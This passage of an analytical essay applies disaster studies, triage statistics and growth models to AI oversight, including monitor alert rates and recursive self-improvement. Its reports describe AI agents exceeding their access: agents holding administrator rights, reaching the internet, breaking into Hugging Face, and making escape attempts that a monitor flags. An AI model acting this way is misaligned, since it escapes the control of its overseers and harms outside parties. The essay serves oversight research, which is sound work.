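Storm forecasters also have the advantage that their forecasts don't affect the hurricane, whereas a CDC warning can change the course of an epidemic.

AI overseers have some of these conditions when they forecast capabilities. METR and AISI test new models every few months on the same sets of tasks, so a forecast of next year's time horizon can be checked fairly soon, and the Forecasting Research Institute and Epoch AI publish scores for such forecasts. But there are fewer independent cases than models, because a few companies build most of the leading models with similar methods.

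Most of these conditions are missing for AI incidents. The public knows the details of only a handful. According to California, OpenAI has disclosed losses of control to investigators, and these would be a useful set of cases if researchers could study them. Feedback can also be very slow, as with Anthropic's January incident. When staff dismiss an alert and nothing happens, they may never learn whether they judged it correctly or were lucky.

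AI forecasters also have no equivalent of the physics that storm forecasters use. A doubling time fitted to past AI models resembles the hurricane centre's baseline, because both extend past behaviour without modelling what drives it. The centre counts a forecast as skilful only if it beats that baseline. The LEAP experts' median forecast of METR's time horizon almost matched the seven-month trend, so by this standard it would score about zero for skill, however accurate it turns out to be.

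AI companies could publish scores for their overseers' forecasts without waiting for better theory or more incidents, but the overseers would first have to make forecasts specific enough to score. Anthropic's risk ratings and METR's expectation about rogue deployments are too vague, and no AI company seems to have published a forecast of how far a particular incident would spread.

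## Why do organisations treat a recorded warning as minor?

Staff have to decide how seriously to take an alert even if they never forecast how far the incident will spread. OpenAI's on-call staff made that decision on 27 June, as did the Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct flags. Studies of older disasters suggest that a warning looks minor when nobody has all the relevant information, or when the underlying fault has done no harm so far. But people are sometimes right to dismiss a warning, even one that later proves serious. Whether they were right depends on how likely serious harm was and what would have been lost by stopping, and anyone who underestimates the speed of escalation will also underestimate the benefit of stopping.

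### Warnings that nobody puts together

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into three disasters. One was at the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Turner argued that such disasters have an "incubation period", often lasting years, in which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate without being noticed or understood. Eventually another event exposes the danger, and the harm follows immediately.

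Turner's 1978 book *Man-Made Disasters*, which the retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes at length, gives several reasons why people miss warning signs. They may hold rigid beliefs about what is dangerous, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a "decoy", a visible problem that hides a bigger one. In complex situations, they may struggle to handle all the information. Safety rules may be out of date, so nobody notices when someone breaks them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst.

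A written warning about colliery tips existed before the Aberfan disaster. A landslide blog hosted by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2016) quotes the official inquiry, which described a memorandum on tips as "full of common-sense". A mining company's chief engineer gave a copy to his son, who later became a senior engineer at the National Coal Board, the owner of the tip. The inquiry thought that following the memorandum would probably have prevented the disaster, but it lay forgotten in a drawer until 1965. Another tip at Aberfan had already slid about 500 metres in 1944.

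In one common pattern, people dealing with the same problem have different information and reach different views of it, and each person may reasonably consider their own part minor. Turner called this a "variable disjunction of information", as quoted in Management Issues' *disaster equals energy plus misinformation*. The pattern describes OpenAI quite well, because the leaders who chose the July repair had not heard of the message board that other staff had seen.

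Turner distinguished incubation from cases in which somebody recognises a danger but responds badly. The June decision seems closer to incubation, because the on-call staff had apparently missed the agents' administrator rights. But Turner's list of reasons is so broad that almost any disaster seems to fit at least one of them. The list is more useful for investigating an accident than for predicting which warning will lead to one.

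### How damaged seals became normal at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explains how NASA came to accept damage to these rings, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Engineers found a departure from expected performance, judged it safe, and then used that judgement as the starting point for assessing the next departure.

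The earliest warnings came before the shuttle flew. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a pressure test in 1977 showed that the metal parts of the joint moved apart when they should have pressed together. Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". Investigators found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, apparently never received copies.

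NASA also took two years to correct the joint's severity rating. In November 1980 it rated the joint 1R, meaning that a failure could destroy the shuttle but a backup existed. NASA admitted in the same entry that nobody could verify that the backup ring would work once the pressure passed about 40% of its maximum. When investigators later showed this wording to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, he said he would have rated the joint 1, meaning it had no backup. NASA made that change in December 1982, about five years after Ray had raised the problem, but managers still did not ground the shuttle.

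Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Nobody reported this at the top-level review before the third flight. As more damage appeared, the two organisations raised the amount they considered acceptable.

The damage on that second flight was the worst ever found on a primary ring in this type of joint. A chart of the deepest burn so far would therefore have stayed flat from 1981 until the accident. An overseer waiting for the damage to get steadily worse would have had no reason to stop the flights.

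Vaughan describes how the pattern of damage reassured engineers. When a flight with less damage or none followed a damaged one, they seemed to have fixed the problem. Some incidents looked too unusual to happen again, while others happened so often that they seemed to show the machine working as predicted.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman criticised the reasoning behind these judgements. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, and that because nobody fully understood the cause, nobody could be sure the next burn would not be three times as deep.

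Past success was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight. If each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would still be a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record ruled out only a risk above about 12% per flight.

Feynman compared the decision to fly again to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejected the comparison, writing that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). A roulette player knows the gun is loaded, but the engineers had convinced themselves that flying was safe. The two accounts are compatible if Feynman was describing the risk and Vaughan what people believed about it. Vaughan's account is more worrying for overseers, because asking people to be more careful will not help if they think they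 already are.

### Who knew about the seals?

The Presidential Commission concluded that the people who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. It thought they would almost certainly have waited if they had known all the facts.

Vaughan says everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for the analysis. They therefore learned of the damage together with the conclusion that it was acceptable. She calls this "structural secrecy", because the way an organisation divides its work hides how serious a problem is, even if nobody is trying to conceal it. NASA's safety office relied on the agency for funding and could not run its own tests. An outside safety panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally.

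The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If leaders lack facts, staff should report more to them. If leaders get the facts with a reassuring rating attached, more reports could reassure them further, and someone outside the team needs to be able to test the rating. Both problems probably existed at NASA, because the people who approved the launch could have known about earlier erosion without knowing about the argument the night before.

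### Do safe organisations look any different?

Every complex organisation has a long list of faults that never cause a disaster, so the important warning may stand out only afterwards. Downer (2010) makes this argument in *Anatomy of a Disaster* about what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", in which several trivial faults combine in an unexpected way. Downer writes that the significance of each fault is "an artifact of hindsight". Perrow did not class the Challenger disaster as a normal accident, but he pointed out that accident investigations leave out similar systems that did not fail.

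Vaughan accepts much of this. She writes that every shuttle mission had anomalies on many parts, so damaged O-rings did not look like the danger signals they later seemed. Her theory does not assume that the engineers ignored something obvious. Turner also warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

Ray's memos are a better answer because they show that, years before the accident, at least one engineer had correctly identified how the joint could fail. However, we would also need to know how many equally alarming memos NASA engineers wrote about parts that never failed. If there were hundreds, his would have been hard to pick out.

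Defenders also point to the shuttle Columbia, which broke apart in 2003 after a piece of foam struck its wing. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and engineers had again come to regard it as acceptable. The investigation board found few differences between the organisational causes of this accident and those of Challenger. This supports Vaughan's theory but is not an independent test of it, because she worked on the board's staff and the board deliberately compared the accident with her findings on Challenger.

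Before an accident, engineers can apply Feynman's test by asking whether the equipment is doing something its design did not allow for and whether they understand why. The O-rings would have failed this test, as would many other parts, given how many anomalies each mission produced. NASA did stop flights for problems it considered clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct.

To test the theory fairly, researchers would count all the anomalies an organisation had accepted and how many of them proved dangerous. After Columbia, NASA created an engineering centre to review recurring problems that staff had judged harmless. A count from such a review would be much better evidence of how sound those judgements were than another study of a disaster.

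### When is it worth stopping?

Suppose that stopping an activity costs c, and that it would avert a loss of L if the problem were going to escalate. If p is the probability of escalation, carrying on costs p × L on average. Stopping is therefore the better choice when

p × L > c, or p > c/L

If c is 1 and L is 200, an overseer should stop whenever the probability exceeds 0.5%. An overseer who stops at exactly that probability will stop 200 times for each loss averted, and 199 of those stops will look unnecessary afterwards. At this ratio, Anthropic's reviewers would have been right to dismiss a flag only if more than 199 in every 200 flags were false.

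The 1987 fire at King's Cross station in London, which killed 31 people, shows how much the decision to respond depends on L. SHP Online reports about 800 earlier fires on the Underground. If that record is a rough guide, the probability that a fire would become a disaster was about one in 800, or 0.12%. With a threshold of 0.5%, staff would have been right to treat each fire as minor. But if the loss was 2,000 times the cost of stopping, the threshold would fall to 0.05% and each fire would have justified a response. The lower threshold seems more reasonable, because closing an escalator does very little harm compared with 31 deaths.

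People who agree on the costs can still disagree about the probability of failure. Feynman found that shuttle engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. If the threshold for stopping flights had been 0.5%, the engineers' estimate would have been above it and the managers' estimate below it.

Schedule pressure raises c by making delay more costly. NASA needed launches to secure its annual funding, and according to Vaughan, it could not delay them to study ambiguous problems thoroughly. If a deadline quadruples c, the threshold rises from 0.5% to 2%. An organisation may also undercount L if most of the loss falls on others, as it fell on Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke in. Counting only a quarter of the loss also raises the threshold to 2%.

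### How speed changes the decision

The loss, L, depends partly on how far the problem will grow before the overseer gets another chance to stop it. Suppose a problem doubles six times before the next review, and the loss grows in proportion, reaching 200. An overseer who thinks the doubling time is twice as long expects only three doublings and a loss of 25. This raises the chance of escalation at which the overseer would stop from 0.5% to 4%. If the actual chance is 2%, the overseer will carry on when they should stop.

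The same mistake can also lower p. If p is the probability that a problem will become serious before the next review, an overseer who expects slow growth will estimate it lower. The overseer then underestimates the danger and also sets a higher threshold for acting on it.

Engineers sometimes say explicitly that they expect a fault to grow slowly. Feynman describes how shuttle officials came to count a cracked turbine blade in the main engines as a failure only if it broke completely, whereas the US aviation regulator counted any crack. The officials argued that a crack took longer to grow than a mission lasted, so inspectors could find it between flights and replace the blade. This turned a safety problem into "merely a maintenance problem". Feynman accepted that they might be right, and three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades that did not break. But he asked how anyone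 knew that cracks always grew slowly enough. The engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so accepting a fault does not always end badly.

A similar belief proved wrong on Aloha Airlines Flight 243 in 1988, when an 18-foot strip of the Boeing 737's fuselage tore away in flight and a flight attendant died. Downer explains that engineers knew about fatigue cracks but thought none could grow between inspections from an undetectable size to 40 inches, the longest tear the fuselage was designed to survive. But tiny cracks around neighbouring rivets could suddenly join into one long crack. An inspector could have measured each crack's growth correctly and still have acted far too late.

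Downer considers the belief logical and well supported at the time, and argues that this makes some accidents unavoidable. A company can still allow for its estimate of speed being wrong. In the example with six doublings, an overseer who thought the two speeds equally likely would expect a loss of 112.5 and stop at a probability of about 0.9%. This is much closer to the correct threshold of 0.5% than to 4%, because the fast case contributes most of the expected loss.

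### What trauma medicine accepts

Paramedics make this kind of decision many times a day, when they have a few minutes to decide whether an injured person needs a specialist trauma centre or can go to an ordinary hospital. Under-triage means sending a severely injured patient to an ordinary hospital, and over-triage means sending someone with minor injuries to a trauma centre.

Medical bodies deliberately tolerate far more over-triage than under-triage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the American College of Surgeons' trauma committee recommends at most 5% under-triage but may accept up to 35% over-triage. A Dutch health institute recommends at most 10% under-triage, according to the same paper. *A Systematic Literature Review of Trauma Systems* puts the American limit for over-triage at 50%, and there is no universal agreement on the figure. The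 limits differ because a severely injured patient in the wrong hospital may die, while an unnecessary trip to a trauma centre mainly takes up staff and beds. Reducing one error also tends to increase the other.

Actual performance can be much worse. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) covered 281,268 injured adults in Ontario between 2009 and 2020. The table leaves out patients who had high-risk injuries but did not meet the definition of severe, because the researchers counted either destination as correct for them.

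| Injury | Went first to a trauma centre | Went first to another hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 13,577 | 23,597 |
| Minor | 28,494 | 203,801 |

Under-triage was 63.5%, more than twelve times the American limit. Over-triage was 12.3% as a share of patients with minor injuries, but patients with minor injuries made up 52.9% of everyone who went straight to a trauma centre. The same decisions can look careful or reckless with hospital beds, depending on the denominator. A company that publishes only a false-alarm rate could create the same confusion.

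Many of these errors may not have been misjudgements. Some patients lived far from a trauma centre, and the guidelines told paramedics to drive past local hospitals only if a trauma centre was within about 30 minutes. Paramedics may also have been unfamiliar with the guidelines or biased by the patient's age or gender. About two-thirds of the patients had been hurt in falls, and their average age was 62. A fall at home may look less alarming than a car crash even when the injuries are just as severe.

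Ontario changed its guidelines in 2015, and under-triage immediately fell by 15.2%. It then rose by 2.4% a year. If both figures are relative changes, about two-thirds of the improvement had disappeared by the end of the study. Tillmann and colleagues conclude that health systems need to keep monitoring triage after they change the rules. Staff at a company that tightens its rules after an incident could similarly drift back towards old habits.

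The size of L is uncertain in medicine too. Tillmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which severely injured patients taken straight to a trauma centre were 30% less likely to die within 48 hours. A small German study, *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation*, found no link between under-triage and deaths within 48 hours. But its patients were already at major trauma centres, and the mistake was failing to call out the trauma team. This mistake is probably less dangerous than taking a patient to the wrong hospital, because specialists are close by if somebody notices it.

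### When most alerts are false

Overseers of AI agents face a harder version of the paramedics' problem, because serious cases are probably much rarer. Suppose that one in 10,000 agent runs involves a serious attempt to escape, and that a monitor catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of other runs. A million runs would produce 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of alerts would be real, even though the monitor is very accurate.

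With a stopping threshold of 0.5%, staff should still act on each of these alerts. But a reviewer has a 61% chance of seeing 50 false alerts in a row, and could then easily conclude that the monitor is useless. Vaughan describes a similar pattern at NASA, where frequent damage came to look routine. The Columbia accident investigation also found that overloaded problem-reporting systems had muted signs of danger.

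Stopping for every alert could make matters worse if it exhausts staff or leads them to switch the monitor off. That extra harm should be included in c, the harm from each stop. If it doubles c, the threshold for stopping rises to 1%, and an alert with a 1% chance of being real becomes borderline. Halving the number of false alerts would roughly double the share that are real, making a stop much easier to justify.

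A company has to recheck alerts that seemed harmless to find out how often its staff wrongly dismiss them. Tillmann and colleagues could measure under-triage because Ontario's hospitals recorded patients' injuries wherever the patients went. An AI company could similarly save each alert's first severity rating and have someone who doesn't know the ratings investigate a random sample of the dismissed alerts. If one in 200 dismissed alerts were real, the company would need to check about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

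## Can an accelerating process be predicted at all?

Any rule for when to stop an activity needs an estimate of how fast the problem will grow. If the growth is accelerating, nobody can make that estimate reliably far ahead, because almost the same early data can lead to very different outcomes. Short-range forecasts are more reliable, as are forecasts of average rates and of rare failures in a model that does not change, and the general arguments against prediction do not rule these out. The hardest case is AI that speeds up AI research, where it is still unclear whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

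### When only the doubling time is uncertain

Suppose a risk grows at a constant rate, but the overseer knows only that its doubling time T is between 3 and 6 months, roughly the range of recent estimates for software and hacking. By the lag formula, the risk grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t months.

| After | T = 6 months | T = 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 16 times |
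| 2 years | 16 times | 256 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The two forecasts of the risk's size differ by a factor of four after one year and 16 after two. The forecasts of when it will reach a given level always differ by a factor of two. The risk reaches 16 times its present level in 12 months at the faster rate and 24 months at the slower one, and 256 times in 24 and 48 months. An overseer can therefore predict when a risk will reach a dangerous level much more precisely than how large it will be in two years.

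### Three curves with the same beginning

The rate itself may also change. Let N be the size of the risk at time t, and let r, K and a be constants. The three standard growth curves are

exponential: dN/dt = rN, so N = N₀e^(rt)

logistic: dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), so N = K / (1 + (K/N₀ − 1)e^(−rt))

hyperbolic: dN/dt = aN², so N = 1 / (a(t* − t))

where N₀ is the size at the start. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Logistic growth slows as N approaches a ceiling, K. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so N reaches infinity at a definite date, t*.

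A process can also start out exponential and become hyperbolic later, for example if dN/dt = rN(1 + N/M). This is the logistic equation with a plus sign instead of a minus sign and a constant M instead of K. While N is small, N/K and N/M are both close to zero, so both equations give nearly exponential growth. The table shows a risk that starts at 1 and initially doubles about every four months, with K and M both set to 100.

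| Months | Logistic | Exponential | Exponential, then hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.5 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 20 | 24 | 32 | 46 |
| 24 | 39 | 64 | 173 |
| 27 | 52 | 108 | Infinite since month 26.6 |

After a year, the highest figure is only 15% above the lowest, a difference that METR's margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 would easily hide. The early data also contain very little information about the ceiling, K, because raising it from 100 to 1,000 would increase the logistic figure after a year by just 6%.

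Real measurements of AI progress have the same problem. Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence that three of the measures had accelerated since 2023. But several accelerating curves fit each measure well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

### Why a slowing epidemic may not be near its peak

Logistic growth slows before it stops, but an overseer may not be able to use the first signs of slowing to spot the turning point precisely. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Predictability* that no one could do this for an epidemic.

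They added lockdown to a standard epidemic model. People enter confinement at a daily rate q and leave it at a daily rate p, because they have essential jobs or break the rules. In the long run, a share p/(p + q) of the people who could catch the disease are still circulating. If each case would infect R₀ people without a lockdown, it eventually infects

R₀ × p/(p + q)

and the lockdown brings the epidemic under control only if this number is below 1. Suppose R₀ is 3. If 30% of people keep circulating, each case infects 0.9 others and the epidemic shrinks. If 40% do, each case infects 1.2 others and it keeps growing. In both cases the curve bends at first, because people are still moving into confinement. A company that sees incidents slow after it adds a safeguard should be similarly cautious, since they may only have moved to a slower exponential.

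Castro and colleagues used Spanish data from 1 to 29 March 2020 to calculate a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring the epidemic to a peak. The peak came around 18 April. This is consistent with the forecast, especially as Spain tightened the lockdown on 30 March, after the data ended. Even after the peak, the end was hard to predict. With data up to 9 May, the plausible dates for active cases to fall below 1,000 still spanned about three months.

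Castro and colleagues attribute the uncertainty more to the mathematics than to the data. They generated error-free figures from their own model, and fitting the model to those figures still allowed a wide range of futures. But their conclusion that exponential growth is "intrinsically unpredictable" is too strong. Their fitting method allowed for errors that the artificial data did not contain, and someone with the right equation and perfect data could in principle calculate the equation's constants exactly. Overseers have neither, so in practice they face much the same limit. In Spain, the forecast made at the peak began to fail after about two weeks.

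### The population curve that reached infinity

An overseer who expects acceleration to continue can be just as wrong. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a nearly hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population over almost two thousand years. They reasoned that people who can communicate get better at overcoming natural hazards as their numbers grow, and so multiply faster. Their curve reached an infinite population on 13 November 2026.

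That Friday has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. But the forecast did well for a long time. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, calls the model surprisingly accurate and notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population exceeded the model's prediction. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, the population stopped following the curve around 2000. For 2020, the curve gave about 27 billion people, more than three times the true number.

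The forecasters gave their date a margin of error of five and a half years. They calculated it from the scatter of past estimates around the curve, so it did not include the possibility that growth would stop following the curve. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's failure to the lack of any resource limit. A limit would have bent the curve, but growth slowed mainly because families had fewer children, which few people would have called a resource limit.

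The growth rate departed from the prediction decades before the total did. In 1987 Umpleby could still publish an article called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", even though the curve by then required growth of about 2.5% a year and actual growth was about 1.8% and had been falling since the late 1960s. An overseer who checks only whether a risk has reached the predicted level can miss a change in its speed for a long time.

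More data would not have removed the infinity. Yakovenko re-examined the claim in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, using figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population grew exponentially at first, then gradually accelerated and became hyperbolic around 1700, much like the last column of the table above. His hyperbola describes the three centuries since then well, but it is useless for predicting the next ten years because it reaches infinity in 2030.

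### Warning signs before an abrupt change

Some systems barely change for years and then shift suddenly, as when a clear lake turns murky. In 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed statistical patterns that might give warning of such shifts. The main one is critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

A simple model shows how to detect this. Suppose a fraction a of any disturbance remains at the next measurement, and new random disturbances have variance σ². The variance of the measurements is then

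σ² / (1 − a²)

If half of each disturbance remains at the next measurement, the variance is 1.3σ². It rises to 5.3σ² if 90% remains and to 50σ² if 99% remains. Successive measurements also become more alike. An overseer could therefore watch for rising variance without knowing where the tipping point is.

Researchers often tested these signals on systems they already knew had collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a Californian trial in which the prosecution argued that an innocent person was very unlikely to match a detailed description. The court needed to know how likely a person who matched was to be innocent. Similarly, these tests can show how often a signal appears before a collapse, but not how likely a collapse is once a signal appears.

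If 80% of collapsing systems show a warning signal, 20% of stable ones do too, and 5% of all systems collapse, then only about 17% of the systems with the signal will collapse. Studying only the systems that shifted can also create a false signal. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) explains that a system which shifts purely by chance must first drift unusually far from its normal state, and this drift raises the variance, which looks like a warning.

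Boettiger and Hastings show in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) that reliable signals can be difficult to identify even when the system behaves exactly as the method assumes. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tested in the field whether temperature signals could distinguish honey bee colonies that later collapsed from those that survived, and found no warning that a beekeeper could use. Anyone who looks for such signals in the logs from before the Hugging Face attack would need to run the same search on months in which nothing happened.

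### When the speed itself causes the failure

A system can also fail without reaching any fixed tipping point if conditions change faster than it can adjust. In *Tipping points in open systems* (2011), Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues call this rate-induced tipping and demonstrate it in a simple climate model.

Safeguards could fail in the same way. For example, a company's safeguards might close 25% of the gap between danger and protection each month, and the company might be safe as long as the gap stays below 10 units. If the danger rises by v units a month, the gap settles at v/0.25. At 2 units a month, it settles at 8, and the company stays safe however high the danger eventually rises. At 4 units a month, the gap would settle at 16, but it passes 10 after about four months, when the danger has risen by 16 units. At 2 units a month, the danger takes eight months to rise that far, and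 the company is still safe when it does.

If the danger grows exponentially, the gap between it and these safeguards does too. With a doubling time of four months, the safeguards would always trail the danger by about 41%, and the gap would eventually exceed any fixed limit. Critical slowing down might give no warning of this, because the company's ability to adjust never weakens. The useful measurements are how fast the danger is rising and how fast the safeguards can follow.

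### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1957 that some predictions are impossible in principle, not just difficult for lack of information. He reasoned that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can scientifically predict what people will discover, because anyone who could do so in detail would already know it. His argument seems to apply to AI progress, which also depends on discoveries.

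Popper's argument is convincing about the content of a discovery. In early July, OpenAI's staff could not have described how agents would next reach the internet, because they would have blocked any route they knew about. But they could have forecast that one agent among hundreds would find some route. Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions.

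Forecasters can also predict the rate of discovery without knowing what the discoveries will be. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year on average. A forecaster could have projected such a rate without foreseeing any individual improvement.

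Popper's argument still applies when one discovery is large enough to change the rate. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a sudden jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A forecaster who extended the existing trend in 2023 would have missed this unless they had also anticipated the method. An overseer inside an AI company has an advantage because they can learn of a discovery months before outsiders do.

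### Warnings that change what happens

Another argument against prediction is that people act on warnings. The Ebola projection assumed that nobody would, and the reaction to it made it impossible to score. Suppose a company would have 100 incidents next year without any warning, and that every 10 incidents in a public forecast lead staff to prevent 6. If the forecast is F, the actual number is

100 − 0.6F

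A forecast of 100 incidents would lead to only 40 because staff would react to it. But a forecaster who knows how staff will react can solve F = 100 − 0.6F and publish a correct forecast of 62.5. Herbert Simon showed in 1954, for election forecasts, that an accurate public forecast can exist even when people react to it, as long as their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

A sudden reaction to a forecast can make an accurate forecast impossible. If the company halts deployment whenever the forecast reaches 50 incidents, and otherwise does nothing, a forecast of 50 or more leads to no incidents and a lower one leads to 100, so every forecast is wrong. Capability thresholds are meant to trigger roughly this kind of response, so public forecasts close to a threshold may be especially likely to make themselves wrong.

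The argument doesn't apply to a forecast that nobody sees, and it doesn't rule out the short-range and conditional forecasts that epidemic modellers can make. Warnings can also speed up what they warn about. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors' expectations largely finance AI companies' budgets, so a convincing forecast of rapid progress could help fund that progress.

### AI that speeds up AI research

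If AI models help researchers build better models, which then help even more, growth could accelerate by itself. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine able to design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues explain why this does not necessarily follow. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms. If other inputs stay fixed, then in the simplest version of their model

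dA/dt = cA^E

where c is a constant and E is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If E is below 1, growth gradually slows. If E is exactly 1, it is exponential, and if E is above 1, it accelerates without any additional researchers or computing power. At E = 2 the equation is the hyperbolic one. In traditional industries E is well below 1, because good ideas become harder to find. AI adds a second path, in which better algorithms produce a better model and the model speeds up research.

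To estimate the strength of this path, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers. If algorithms and research effort have both been tripling every year, research has a return of about 1. Each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The unknown number, e, is how much research effort increases for each additional point on the index. Acceleration sustains itself if

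1 × e × 6.5 > 1, or e > 0.15

so each point must make research about 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity is about 9% for each point Claude improves. Anthropic's engineers reported being four times as productive with Claude, which had gained 16 points since early 2025 (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The researchers think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true gain may be lower. On this evidence the feedback does not yet sustain itself, but they caution that it appears to be strengthening.

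The result depends heavily on the estimates used. In the table, research effort always triples each year, and only the rate at which algorithms improve varies. Cunningham and colleagues collected the estimates of that rate.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Stage of training | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | Pre-training, largest models | 18% |
| 3 times | Pre-training | 15% |
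| 3.5 times | All stages | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 7% |

Under the highest estimate, a 9% gain would already be enough. But that estimate is also the most recent, and research effort may now be growing faster than threefold, which would raise the required gain again. The timing of the gain also matters. If most of the fourfold increase came with the latest nine points, the current gain per point would be just above 15%. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. Cunningham and colleagues list what the companies could publish, including how much they spend on running AI models for research.

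Even if the feedback sustained itself, it might not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can improve only one. Making that one infinitely efficient would only halve the total computing power needed. A spurt could also end because of shortages of data, chips or human judgement, or because of local opposition, which helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

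Acceleration may also be hard to see when it starts. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. In the equation above, if E is 1.1, a tenfold improvement in algorithms raises their percentage growth rate by only 26%. The same paper finds that companies that share improvements can together form a self-amplifying system even if none does alone. Measurements inside a single company could therefore miss the self-amplification.

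### What the developers have measured

The most detailed measurements come from Anthropic, where METR found this autumn that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI help accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once progress reaches twice its earlier speed. The company said in August that it had not reached that point, but METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times, so it may or may not have done so.

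METR ruled out additional computing power as the explanation for the speed-up. It concluded that hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started it but could not explain why it lasted. However, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of the report, saying the details might help other companies develop similar techniques. That is plausible, but outsiders have to take the figure largely on trust. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and was about to sell shares to the public.

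Even if the figure is right, it does not show that progress will keep accelerating. Rodriguez says the line of Anthropic's test scores suddenly became about twice as steep around October 2025. A large one-time boost to research from AI would produce a single change of slope like this. Self-sustaining acceleration would make the line steeper and steeper, but a year of noisy scores may be too short to distinguish the two. thezvi stresses METR's finding that there were no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far. This is evidence against an immediate slowdown, but the world's population also seemed to face no obstacle while it was ahead of its predicted curve.

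Other measurements are harder to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–24. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

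At OpenAI, the share of research computing power that goes to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months, doubling in less than a month on average. That rate cannot continue for long, because a share cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI also reports that the median researcher's daily use of AI, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October, to $2,400. These figures measure inputs to research, which can grow much faster than its output. Still, when OpenAI's researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

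The companies' official positions are also changing. *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, reports that OpenAI has rated its newest Astra model High for AI self-improvement. If the report is right, OpenAI has made a judgement about what the model can do, which does not show that E has passed 1.

### Forecasting how often rare failures will appear

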